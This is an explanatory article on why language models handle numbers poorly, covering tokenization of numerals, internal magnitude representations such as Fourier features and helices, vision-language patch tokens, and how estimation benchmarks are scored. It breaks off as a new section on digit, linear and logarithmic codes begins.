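# Why language models struggle to estimate magnitude, distance and volume

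## How a language model takes in and gives out a number

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program around the network picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way, and almost all of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

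Language models are known to handle questions about quantity poorly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, lists elementary errors: models have put 9.11 above 9.9, left the minus sign off a subtraction, and failed on sums only slightly longer than those in their training data. A common explanation makes three claims. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, carry no information about how large a number is; transformers cannot do geometry; and scaling a model up by adding parameters, the values that training adjusts, does not help. Each claim has its own evidence and is partly right.

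The question "How long is the diagonal of a box measuring 30 × 40 × 120 cm, and how many litres does the box hold?" can show where a quantity goes inside a model. The answers are 130 cm and 144 litres.

### From text to tokens and back

Before the neural network runs, a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Its tokenizer splits numerals into single digits, so 120 becomes three tokens, while in some other models it is one.

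The model then looks up each index in a table to get the token's embedding, a long list of values called a vector. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the table has 1.41 billion parameters, or about 5,400 values per token. Ni points out that each number token is a separate category in the table, and nothing in the table's design places 10 between 9 and 11. The claim that tokens carry no magnitude is right about this design, but training can still arrange the vectors by size, and later parts of the network can compute a size from them.

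Those later parts are a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the embeddings, and $h_\ell$ holds the hidden states after layer $\ell$, one vector per token. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights that sum to 1 over that token and all earlier ones, then takes the weighted average of their vectors. MLP is the feed-forward block, which applies the same function to each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can survive to a late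 one.

In the box question, the lengths 30, 40 and 120 sit at different positions, and only attention can bring them together at the position where the answer has to start. The feed-forward blocks can then transform the combined vector, but the model has only a few dozen layers in which to compute the next token.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry and rescales the scores into probabilities. The model produces numbers only through this process, called next-token prediction. Gemma 4 writes 130 as three predictions, 1, 3 and 0, and until the numeral ends, the 1 could still begin 13 or 1,300. The surrounding program can take the most probable token each time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get 130 on one run and 125 on the next.

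The usual training penalty depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct token, not on how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the correct digit is 1 and the model gave it a low probability, the penalty is the same whether the model favored 2 or 9.

### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

Hidden states come without labels, so researchers need some way to find out whether one of them contains, for instance, the size of a numeral. The standard tool is a linear probe, a very simple model that predicts a property from a hidden state $h$ by a weighted sum:

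$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

The language model stays fixed, and only $W$ and $b$ are fitted. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted such probes at every layer to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at the last token of its numeral. Both 580 and 5.8 × 10² have the value 9.18 on that scale. Every doubling adds 1, so an error of a given size on the scale is the same percentage error for small numbers and large ones. If the probe then predicts well for numerals not used in the fitting, the layer's hidden state encodes magnitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

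Even if a probe can read a property from a model's activations, the model may not use that property. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, such as the number of digits in a numeral, which closely tracks its size. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

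Two checks help. In a control task, researchers give the inputs random labels and fit the probe again; if it does almost as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones says little. The second check intervenes in the model. For a property with a single probe direction $w$, amnesic probing deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

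and lets the rest of the network run on what remains. If the answers get worse, the deleted part probably mattered, though the deletion can damage neighbouring information as well. If they stay the same, the question stays open, because the model may hold the same information in a second place. Yuchi and colleagues ran no such intervention, and they put the limit of their own method in five words: "Probing reveals representation, not usage."

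### How an image enters

Someone who wants to know how much a box holds may have only a photograph of it. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images or video, and most VLMs add two components in front of the layers described above. The first, a neural network called a vision encoder, divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and computes a vector for each. A smaller component then merges neighbouring vectors and converts them to the same length as the language model's own vectors.

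According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 patches. Averaging reduces the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. In the Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba's Qwen team, a small network merges every four neighbouring vectors into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). After this step, the language model has no special treatment for pictures. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the Qwen 2.5 models the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

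The designs differ in how much image detail they keep. Gemma 4 allows up to 1,120 visual tokens per image, and its 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder, instead using a single matrix multiplication to convert squares of 48 × 48 pixels into vectors. None of these steps provides a physical scale, because a patch records colours, and a small box near the camera can fill as many patches as a large one further away.

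### Calculation, recall and estimation

The question of what a container holds can call for three quite different things, and test results for one say little about the others.

If the text gives dimensions of 30 × 40 × 120 cm, it contains everything needed to calculate the volume exactly. The only right answer is 144 litres, so 143 litres is wrong.

A model asked for the capacity of a standard 20-foot shipping container has no measurements in the text to work from, so it must recall the answer from what its parameters retain from training. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests recall with questions such as the height of a named mountain in metres above sea level or the population of a named city.

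Judging the size of an unfamiliar box from a photograph is estimation from evidence. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) has 10,813 such questions, each with one image and a request such as "How tall is this microwave?", which the model must answer in centimetres. The true sizes for 331 of them were taken with a tape measure. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested estimation without images by asking six leading models for quantities they could neither look up nor derive. The models answered with probability distributions, since a single figure would hide the uncertainty. These distributions were only about as informative as five samples from the real data.

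Recall is hard to distinguish from estimation. Microwaves are similar in height, so a model can give a decent height for the one in the picture from its prior, the answer it would give without the picture, and the result will look like a measurement.

### Answering at once, in steps or with a tool

If a model answers the box question directly, it must do all the squaring, adding and root-taking in its hidden states, during the single pass through the layers that produces the first digit of 130.

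The model can also write out steps. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so once it has written "30² = 900", later passes can use the 900 without computing it again. Many recent models do this at length before they reply. For example, Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, and Qwen3-VL comes in thinking and non-thinking variants.

Ni measured the effect on Google's Gemini 3, using a benchmark of elementary number tasks and two settings for the amount of thinking. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal thinking to 85.0% with the high setting. On numbers within that range, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, so thinking also introduced errors. The high setting used about 21 times as many tokens per question, 6,247 against 293. The gain on long numbers came without any increase in scale, so when a newer model does better than an older one, scale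 may not be the reason. If anything, the comparison understates the difference between answering directly and writing out the work. Replies on the minimal setting averaged 169 tokens, far more than a bare number needs, so the model was probably still writing out some of its work.

The remaining way is to call a tool. The model writes a short request in a fixed format, a program outside the model carries it out, and the result is added to the text as further tokens. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives models a calculator and problems that range from 20 + 20 to the product of an eleven-digit and a twelve-digit number. The calculator removes only the arithmetic errors. For the box, the model still has to choose the right formula, copy the three lengths correctly and convert cubic centimetres to litres. With a photograph, a calculator is of little use until a person or another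 tool supplies the lengths.

A benchmark score means little without knowing whether the test let the model work in steps or use a calculator. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can work in steps, and a correct answer obtained with a calculator doesn't show whether the model can do the arithmetic in its own layers.

### Scoring an estimate

An estimate has to be scored by how close it is to the true value, whereas a calculation only has to be checked for the right answer. Scoring an estimate therefore starts with extracting a number from the model's reply. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, a small program takes the first number in the reply, so "0.45 m" in answer to a question about centimetres would count as 0.45 cm. A mistake in the unit would then look like a large error about size.

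The simplest measure is the absolute error, the gap in centimetres between the estimate $\hat{y}$ and the true value $y$. But a 10 cm error is large for a mug and very small for a room, so relative error divides the gap by the true value, giving $|\hat{y} - y| / y$.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, built a score on it for VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Some of the questions ask for metric estimates, answers in real units, such as the distance from a keyboard to a TV in metres. Their score, mean relative accuracy (MRA), compares the relative error with ten tolerances and reports the share that the estimate meets:

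$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \ldots,\, 0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left( \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta \right)$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ten values of $\theta$ give tolerances from 0.50 down to 0.05. If a bench is 100 cm long and a model answers 130, the relative error is 0.3. That is within the tolerances of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, but not 0.30, because the error must be strictly less than the tolerance. The estimate passes 4 of the 10 thresholds, so its MRA is 0.4. An answer of 70 also scores 0.4.

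Any answer of 150 or more, or of 50 or less, scores zero, so an estimate of 150 counts the same as one of 15,000. This keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the average. *Ill-Posed by Design* averages absolute errors, so it had to cap every answer at 10,000 cm to limit their effect. The scoring is also more lenient for long distances. An error of 10 cm gives an MRA of 0.6 on a gap of half a metre but a perfect 1 on a gap of five metres. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, points out that distances in the original are mostly short, which makes its scoring stricter than it appears.

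A high MRA shows that a model's answers were close to the true values, but not how the model reached them. *ReVSI* tested whether the answers depended on what the video showed by asking models for the sizes of objects in videos and then replacing every frame with black. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 68.6 to 0.3. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, another open model, scored 70.2 on the real videos and 48.6 on the black ones, where it could only have relied on its prior about the usual size of such objects.

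## How tokenisation splits numerals

A model's tokenizer determines whether 120 becomes one token or three. Developers fix the tokenizer before training. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a method from data compression that builds a vocabulary from sequences of characters that often occur together.

### Merges follow frequency

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the procedure for building a tokenizer's vocabulary. The procedure starts with a large body of text and a vocabulary of single characters. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the text, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces each occurrence of the pair with that token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To split new text, the tokenizer starts with single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

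If the text mentions many recent years, the first merges among digits might turn 2 and 0 into 20, then 1 and 9 into 19, then 20 and 19 into 2019. The tokenizer would then have a single token for 2019 but split 2018 into 20|1|8, 1920 into 19|20 and 2190 into 2|19|0. The splits don't depend on place value, which is what a digit is worth because of its position, so the token 19 means 19 hundreds in 1920 but 19 tens in 2190.

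OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 keep some numerals whole and split others into pieces. *GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer has single tokens for only 916 of the first 10,000 integers. Such a vocabulary can include 710 but not 711, and two numerals of the same length can split in different places. Researchers who wanted consistent results from these models put spaces or commas between the digits.

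### Schemes in current use

Most developers no longer let frequency decide how numerals split. Their tokenizers apply a rule to every run of digits, usually one of two. The first makes each digit a separate token. The second splits the numeral from the left into chunks of three, leaving one or two digits at the end if the length is not a multiple of three.

Both rules are still in use among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *MoMaTune* (2026) lists the schemes that many current models use, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) adds those of OpenAI's recent open models.

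| Scheme | How 12345 splits | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Merges by frequency | Depends on the training text | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 2.5 to 3.5, Gemma 4 |
| Chunks of up to three, from the left | 123, 45 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, OpenAI's recent open models, Llama 3, OLMo 2, phi-4 |

A seven-digit numeral takes three tokens when it is split into chunks of up to three digits, and seven when each digit is its own token. Chunking therefore makes it possible to train a model on more numbers with the same amount of computation. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose it for this reason.

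For closed models, the scheme has to be inferred. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) used the token counts that the developers' own services report. The count rose by one for every three digits for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by one for every digit for Gemini 2.5. Newer Claude models may differ. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer in April 2026, and found that a long text took 1.46 times as many tokens as before. OpenAI's tokenizer seems to have changed less. Willison cites an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts on 31 test texts, so GPT-6 probably still splits numerals into groups of three digits.

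### The same token at different sizes

A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into 123|4 and 12345 into 123|45. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first numeral, 12,300 in the second and 123,000 in 123456. The box from the previous section holds 144 litres, or 144000 cubic centimetres, and both numerals begin with the token 144.

*IGC* (2025), which analysed how Llama 3.1 splits numerals, points out that a token's place value depends on the length of the whole numeral, which the token itself does not indicate. Attention cannot supply that length, because it only reaches back to earlier tokens. When the model processes 123 at the start of a longer numeral, its hidden state cannot yet determine whether the number is in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands. This first becomes possible at the numeral's last token, where Yuchi and colleagues fitted their probes.

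Single-digit tokens make this difficulty more regular but do not remove it, since the leading 1 still stands for a thousand in 1234 and ten thousand in 12345. Each token covers exactly one place, so a model can line up two numerals by shifting one of them a whole number of tokens. With three-digit chunks taken from the left, the units digit of 1234 has its own token, while the units digit of 12345 shares the token 45 with the tens digit. Chunking from the right gives 1|234 and 12|345, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

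Neither direction of chunking makes nearby numbers look alike. In a vocabulary with three-digit chunks, 799 and 800 are separate tokens. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan, 2023) uses the same pair to criticise splitting by frequency, which turned 799 into 79|9. Splitting into single digits gives 7|9|9 and 8|0|0, which also have no tokens in common, whereas 799 and 199 share two of their three. Shared tokens reflect shared digits, which are a poor guide to whether two numbers are close.

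### Chunking from the left and from the right

Singh and Strouse measured how the direction of chunking affects addition. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. They could not choose the tokens directly, so they controlled the chunking with commas, which always become separate tokens. The digits of 8302080 are split into the chunks 830|208|0, while those of 8,302,080 are split into 8|302|080. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

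The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows how the direction of chunking affects addition. If the numbers are split from the right into groups of three digits, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two matching chunks: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. If they are split from the left, the sum is 830|208|0 plus 352|945|6, and the answer is 118|315|36. The leading chunks, with 1 carried from the chunks after them, add up to 1,183, which is one digit too long for a token. The model has to write 118 and start the next token with the 3. Every later digit then has a different position within its token than the corresponding digits in the numbers being added.

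This happens whenever the answer is longer than both numbers being added. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 on 400 such problems, and it solved 33 (8.25%). In 365 of the 367 failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, which is where the second output token starts. When the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, GPT-3.5 did about as well with plain numerals as with commas. The number of carries made no clear difference.

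Singh and Strouse ran controls to test whether the commas helped for other reasons. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so the benefit did not come from the familiarity of commas. Extra tokens that left the chunks unchanged did not help, so having more steps in which to compute does not explain the benefit either. The models also did nearly as well when the examples led them to copy out the problem with commas before answering, which shows that they could regroup the digits, but only by writing them down.

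These results are for models from 2023. The gap had already narrowed in a GPT-4 version from June of that year, though it widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Bie and colleagues looked for the gap in models from 2025, using 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for only the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short chunk at the end.

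Many of the wrong answers were correct sums of misaligned numbers, with one number shifted sideways before the addition, usually by one token. The shift was most often three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and nearly always one digit in the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemma 3, which read single digits. But the single-digit models misaligned numbers more often overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may even protect against this error. Carrying was the other main source of mistakes, and it accounted for most of those by Claude Opus 4.1. A model would carry a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or fail to carry from one that added up to 10, roughly as if each such column had an independent chance of error. Splitting numerals differently would not obviously fix these carrying errors.

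### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known numerical error of language models is saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Many writers blame the tokenizer. According to Ni, it splits 9.11 into 9|.|11 and 9.9 into 9|.|9, and a model that compares the final tokens ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, writes that the weakness "stems largely from tokenization", but gives no experiment to support this.

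A model can rank 9.11 above 9.8 even when its tokenizer does not make 11 a single token. Qwen2.5-7B receives 9.11 as 9|.|1|1, so it can compare the first 1 after the point with the 8 in 9.8. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), it still chose 9.11, with the written reasoning that 11 is greater than 8. The tokenizer had kept the two 1s separate, so the model must have combined them and treated them as a whole number.

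Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, which reads digits in chunks, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was wrong in 95% of runs in its normal chat format, in 100% in a question-and-answer layout, and in none when the prompt was plain text ending in "Answer:", although the numerals were the same each time. The model always took the most probable token, so 1,000 runs of one prompt amount to little more than one observation, and the other pairs that Sandoval tried are better evidence. In the question-and-answer layout, the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. A model that compared the chunks after the point would have failed on all three, because the smaller number in each pair has the larger chunk. Besides 9.8 and 9.11, the only pair Llama got wrong was 10.9 and 10.11.

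The competing explanation is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in much of the text that models learn from. *9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025), a post on a testing-software company's blog, lists software versions, chapter numbers and Bible verses as examples. People also write 11 September as 9.11, but a date would not explain why 10.11 caused trouble. Version numbers might, since 10.9 and 10.11 were both releases of Apple's Mac operating system. This explanation fits the errors better than the splitting of numbers into chunks does, because it allows for models that fail despite reading one digit at a time and for decimals that cause no trouble. The evidence is indirect, though, and confirming it would take an experiment that removed such text from the training data.

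Liang's July 2025 test shows that the answer depends on whether 9.9 and 9.11 are read as decimals or as version numbers. Every model he tried correctly chose 9.9 when asked simply which was bigger. When he asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11 but explained its choice as if the two were decimals. Developers had probably trained the models towards the decimal reading, and some models now applied it to version numbers too.

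The original question is therefore no longer a good test of a leading model, though similar errors have persisted. Bie and colleagues cite a user's report that the chat version of GPT-5 could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. Ni tested models from 2026 on decimals of increasing length and recorded how long the decimals could get before each model's accuracy fell below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 handled much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. Ni takes this as a sign that different tokenizers produce different weak spots. But Claude Opus 4.6 predates Anthropic's change of tokenizer, and both it and GPT-5.4 probably read numerals in chunks of three digits. If so, the difference between those two must come from something else, such as their training data.

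### What a different split changes

Showing that the tokenizer causes models' trouble with numbers requires experiments in which only the tokenizer differs, and such experiments exist for small models. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model with single-digit tokens reached 90% accuracy on arithmetic with numbers from 10 to 99 about 6.6 times sooner than one with OLMo 2's tokens, which cover whole numbers up to 999. With whole-number tokens, the model first has to learn that 47 is 4 tens and 7 units. The tokenizer can also affect whether a model learns such structure at all. When *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared tokenizers on six-digit addition, the model with three-digit chunks learned which numbers end in the same digit, but the one that received most numbers as single tokens did not.

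Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that how a model writes numbers matters, not how it reads them. To write 578 as one token, a model has to choose among 1,000 numbers at once, and the training penalty doesn't show which digit was wrong. To write 5, 7 and 8 separately, it makes three choices among ten digits and gets a penalty for each. Baeumel and colleagues trained four versions of a small transformer on three-digit addition, with digits or whole numbers as input and digits or whole numbers as output. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that every carry was known by the time the model needed it.

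The versions that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably whether they read digits or whole numbers, as the argument predicts. The final scores fit the argument less well. Among the five best runs of each version, the version that read and wrote digits reached 100%, and the one that read and wrote whole numbers reached 85.3%. But the version that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, slightly more than the 98.6% for the version that read whole numbers and wrote digits. The output format made the larger difference to how training went, but splitting the input into digits evidently helped too.

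Writing single digits may not improve a model already trained on chunks. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) made IBM's Granite 4.2, which was trained on chunks, write numbers one digit at a time, and its score on 60 school-level word problems fell from 41 to 22. In four of the 19 new failures, the model's output cast doubt on arithmetic that was correct. The score of Qwen 3.5, which already writes single digits, did not fall under the same treatment.

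Differences in tokenisation also make finished models hard to compare. When one model beats another at arithmetic, part of the gap may come from how each splits numerals. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference. Only 11 mentioned how any of their models split numerals.

Almost all these results concern exact arithmetic, and splitting numerals into single digits has a weaker record on rough estimates of size. Thawani and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to fill in missing numbers in sentences such as "Tigers weigh [MASK] lbs." and checked whether its answers had the right order of magnitude. On financial news, 63.6% did when numerals were split by frequency and 52.2% when they were split into single digits. On scientific articles, the figures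 were 68.0% and 55.1%. Single digits did better only on a set consisting mostly of prices, by 33.0% to 29.1%. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these gaps may not be the same size in current models.

*MoMaTune* tested current models' sensitivity to magnitude by changing one digit in a record of numbers and measuring how far the model's vector for the record moved. In 0.4271, a change to the first decimal digit alters the value a thousand times as much as the same change to the fourth. But the first-decimal change moved the vector only about twice as far in Qwen3-14B and 1.1 times as far in Gemma-4-12B, which both split numerals into single digits, and 1.5 times as far in Llama-3.1-8B, which splits them into multi-digit chunks.

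## What models hold inside about a number's size

The embedding table's design does not order numbers, so a model can only learn their sizes through training. Researchers have found that trained models encode size, but the same vectors also encode which digits a numeral contains, and the two are hard to separate.

### A number line in small models

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shah, Marupudi and colleagues looked for three patterns known from psychology. When people judge which of two numbers is larger, they answer faster for 1 and 9 than for 1 and 2 (the distance effect) and faster for 1 and 2 than for 8 and 9 (the size effect). They also answer faster as the ratio between the numbers grows (the ratio effect). According to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), these effects together point to a mental number line on a logarithmic scale,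 where larger numbers are closer together.

A model has no reaction times, so Shah and colleagues instead measured how similar two numbers' vectors are, assuming that numbers with more similar vectors are harder to tell apart. They tested six models with 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9. On average, the distance between two numbers explained 95% of the variation in similarity, and their ratio explained 79%. The size effect was strong only for digits (84%), and weaker for number words such as "four".

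Shah and colleagues averaged the pairs at each distance or size before doing the fits behind the first and last of these figures, so those two fits look better than they would for individual pairs. The models also received each number as one token, so the results don't test the models' grasp of place value. Still, the results show that a model can learn the rough order of small numbers from text alone.

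### Fourier features

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, used vocabularies in which each of several hundred integers has its own token, enough to reveal patterns that repeat every ten numbers. They put the embeddings in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. Many pretrained models had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in addition to the slow waves that would dominate if the embeddings recorded only size. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. These components are called Fourier features.

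To find out what the waves do, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then converted the output of each layer's attention and feed-forward block into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some blocks raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised those of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The five strongest waves were enough to single out 108. The slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones distinguished the exact number from those nearby.

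The model's intermediate answers followed the same order. Between layers 20 and 30 they were mostly wrong, but often within 10 of the right number.

Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy did not fall when they removed the slow waves from the model's attention or the fast waves from its feed-forward blocks. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks mainly estimate size and that attention mainly works out remainders. The same network, trained on addition from random starting values, developed no Fourier features and was less accurate. When it started with the embeddings that the pretrained model had learned from ordinary text, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums.

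### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these waves with a term for size. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right]$$

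The nine entries of $B(a)$ are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix $C$, fitted to the model's hidden states, maps these nine entries to the thousands of values in a hidden state. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. The period-10 circle is like a clock face with ten hours, and the period-2 circle has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. A circle combined with a steadily growing term, here the number itself, traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure a generalized helix.

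Circles are useful for addition because two numbers can be added by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, a few attention heads (parallel units within an attention step), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

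Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone would not show this. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's hidden state during a run. They changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote its hidden state with the nine-entry fit for the original number. If the fit contains the information needed for the sum, the score of the original answer should rise.

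| What they inserted | Rise in the original answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| A general-purpose compression of the hidden state | 6.13 |
| Powers of $a$ | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real hidden state. Removing the helix hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. But the circles alone did nearly as well as the full helix, so the linear term, which grows steadily with a number's size, contributes little to addition.

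The helix worked less well for other tasks. When the models multiplied by 1.5, the general-purpose compression raised the score by 6.65 and the helix by only 5.16, so hidden states probably hold structure that the helix misses. The fit also covers only the numbers 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors' values along their direction of greatest variation change abruptly at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers are encoded somewhat differently.

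### How 790 can end up closer to 800 than 799

The formula can place two neighbouring numbers far apart. The table compares 800 with 799 and with 790 on each component.

| Component | 800 and 799 | 800 and 790 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 1 apart | 10 apart |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 36° | 0° |
| Period 100 | 3.6° | 36° |

On the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, 800 and 790 are at the same point, while 799 is half a turn, a fifth of a turn and a tenth of a turn away, respectively. Only the linear term and the period-100 circle place 799 closer to 800 than 790. If all four circles had a radius of 1 and the linear term were left out, 799 would be 2.40 from 800, and 790 would be 0.62 from 800.

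In real models, the components differ in size. In GPT-J the circles get larger as the period gets longer, which favours 799, and a large enough linear term could reverse the order. The numbers 80, 79 and 70, which are inside the range Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, give exactly the same angles. The calculation therefore shows how the code can blur which numbers are close together, but not how much it does so in a given model.

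A code that keeps neighbouring numbers far apart helps with arithmetic. If the answer is 800, then 799 is wrong, and the separation makes that mistake less likely. For an estimate of a tank's capacity in litres, the two are interchangeable. A later layer can still recover the order of numbers by giving weight only to the components that track size, as a linear probe does, but any comparison of whole vectors also includes the circular components.

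### Which remainders a model learns

A model may have a strong wave in its embeddings without being able to use it. *Convergent Evolution* found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including word vectors that predate transformers. Even without a model, the waves appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

The paper then fitted linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding, scored from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger period-10 waves after training on the same text, but probes on it did no better than guessing. Its average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and in 4 differed, but the vectors within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

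In pretrained models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, probes read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Other divisors were harder:

- For division by 3, the score rose from 34 in Llama 3.2 1B to 74 in Llama 3.2 3B and 99.8 in Llama 3 8B.
- For division by 7, every model was near chance except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.

This is some evidence that scale helps, though the models also differ in their training data. Knowing a number's remainder after division by 7 is also of little use for estimating a length.

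Much of the information comes from the words around the numbers. Replacing the numbers in the training text with number sequences from other documents lowered the last-digit score from 85 to 29.

The tokenizer matters most when a model trains on addition alone. In that setting, models learned remainders when numbers were split into three-digit chunks, but not when each number was a single token. With chunks, each output token is the sum of two chunks, plus any carry, with the thousands dropped. The model must therefore compute the remainder after division by 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. Sums that fit in one token don't require this step. When the researchers used base 15 instead, the model learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. These divisors reflect how people write numbers, and a length of 80 cm has no special relation to one of 70 cm, although both numbers end in 0.

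### Digits, logarithms and straight lines

Other researchers have described the code differently, as separate digits, a straight line or a logarithmic scale. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

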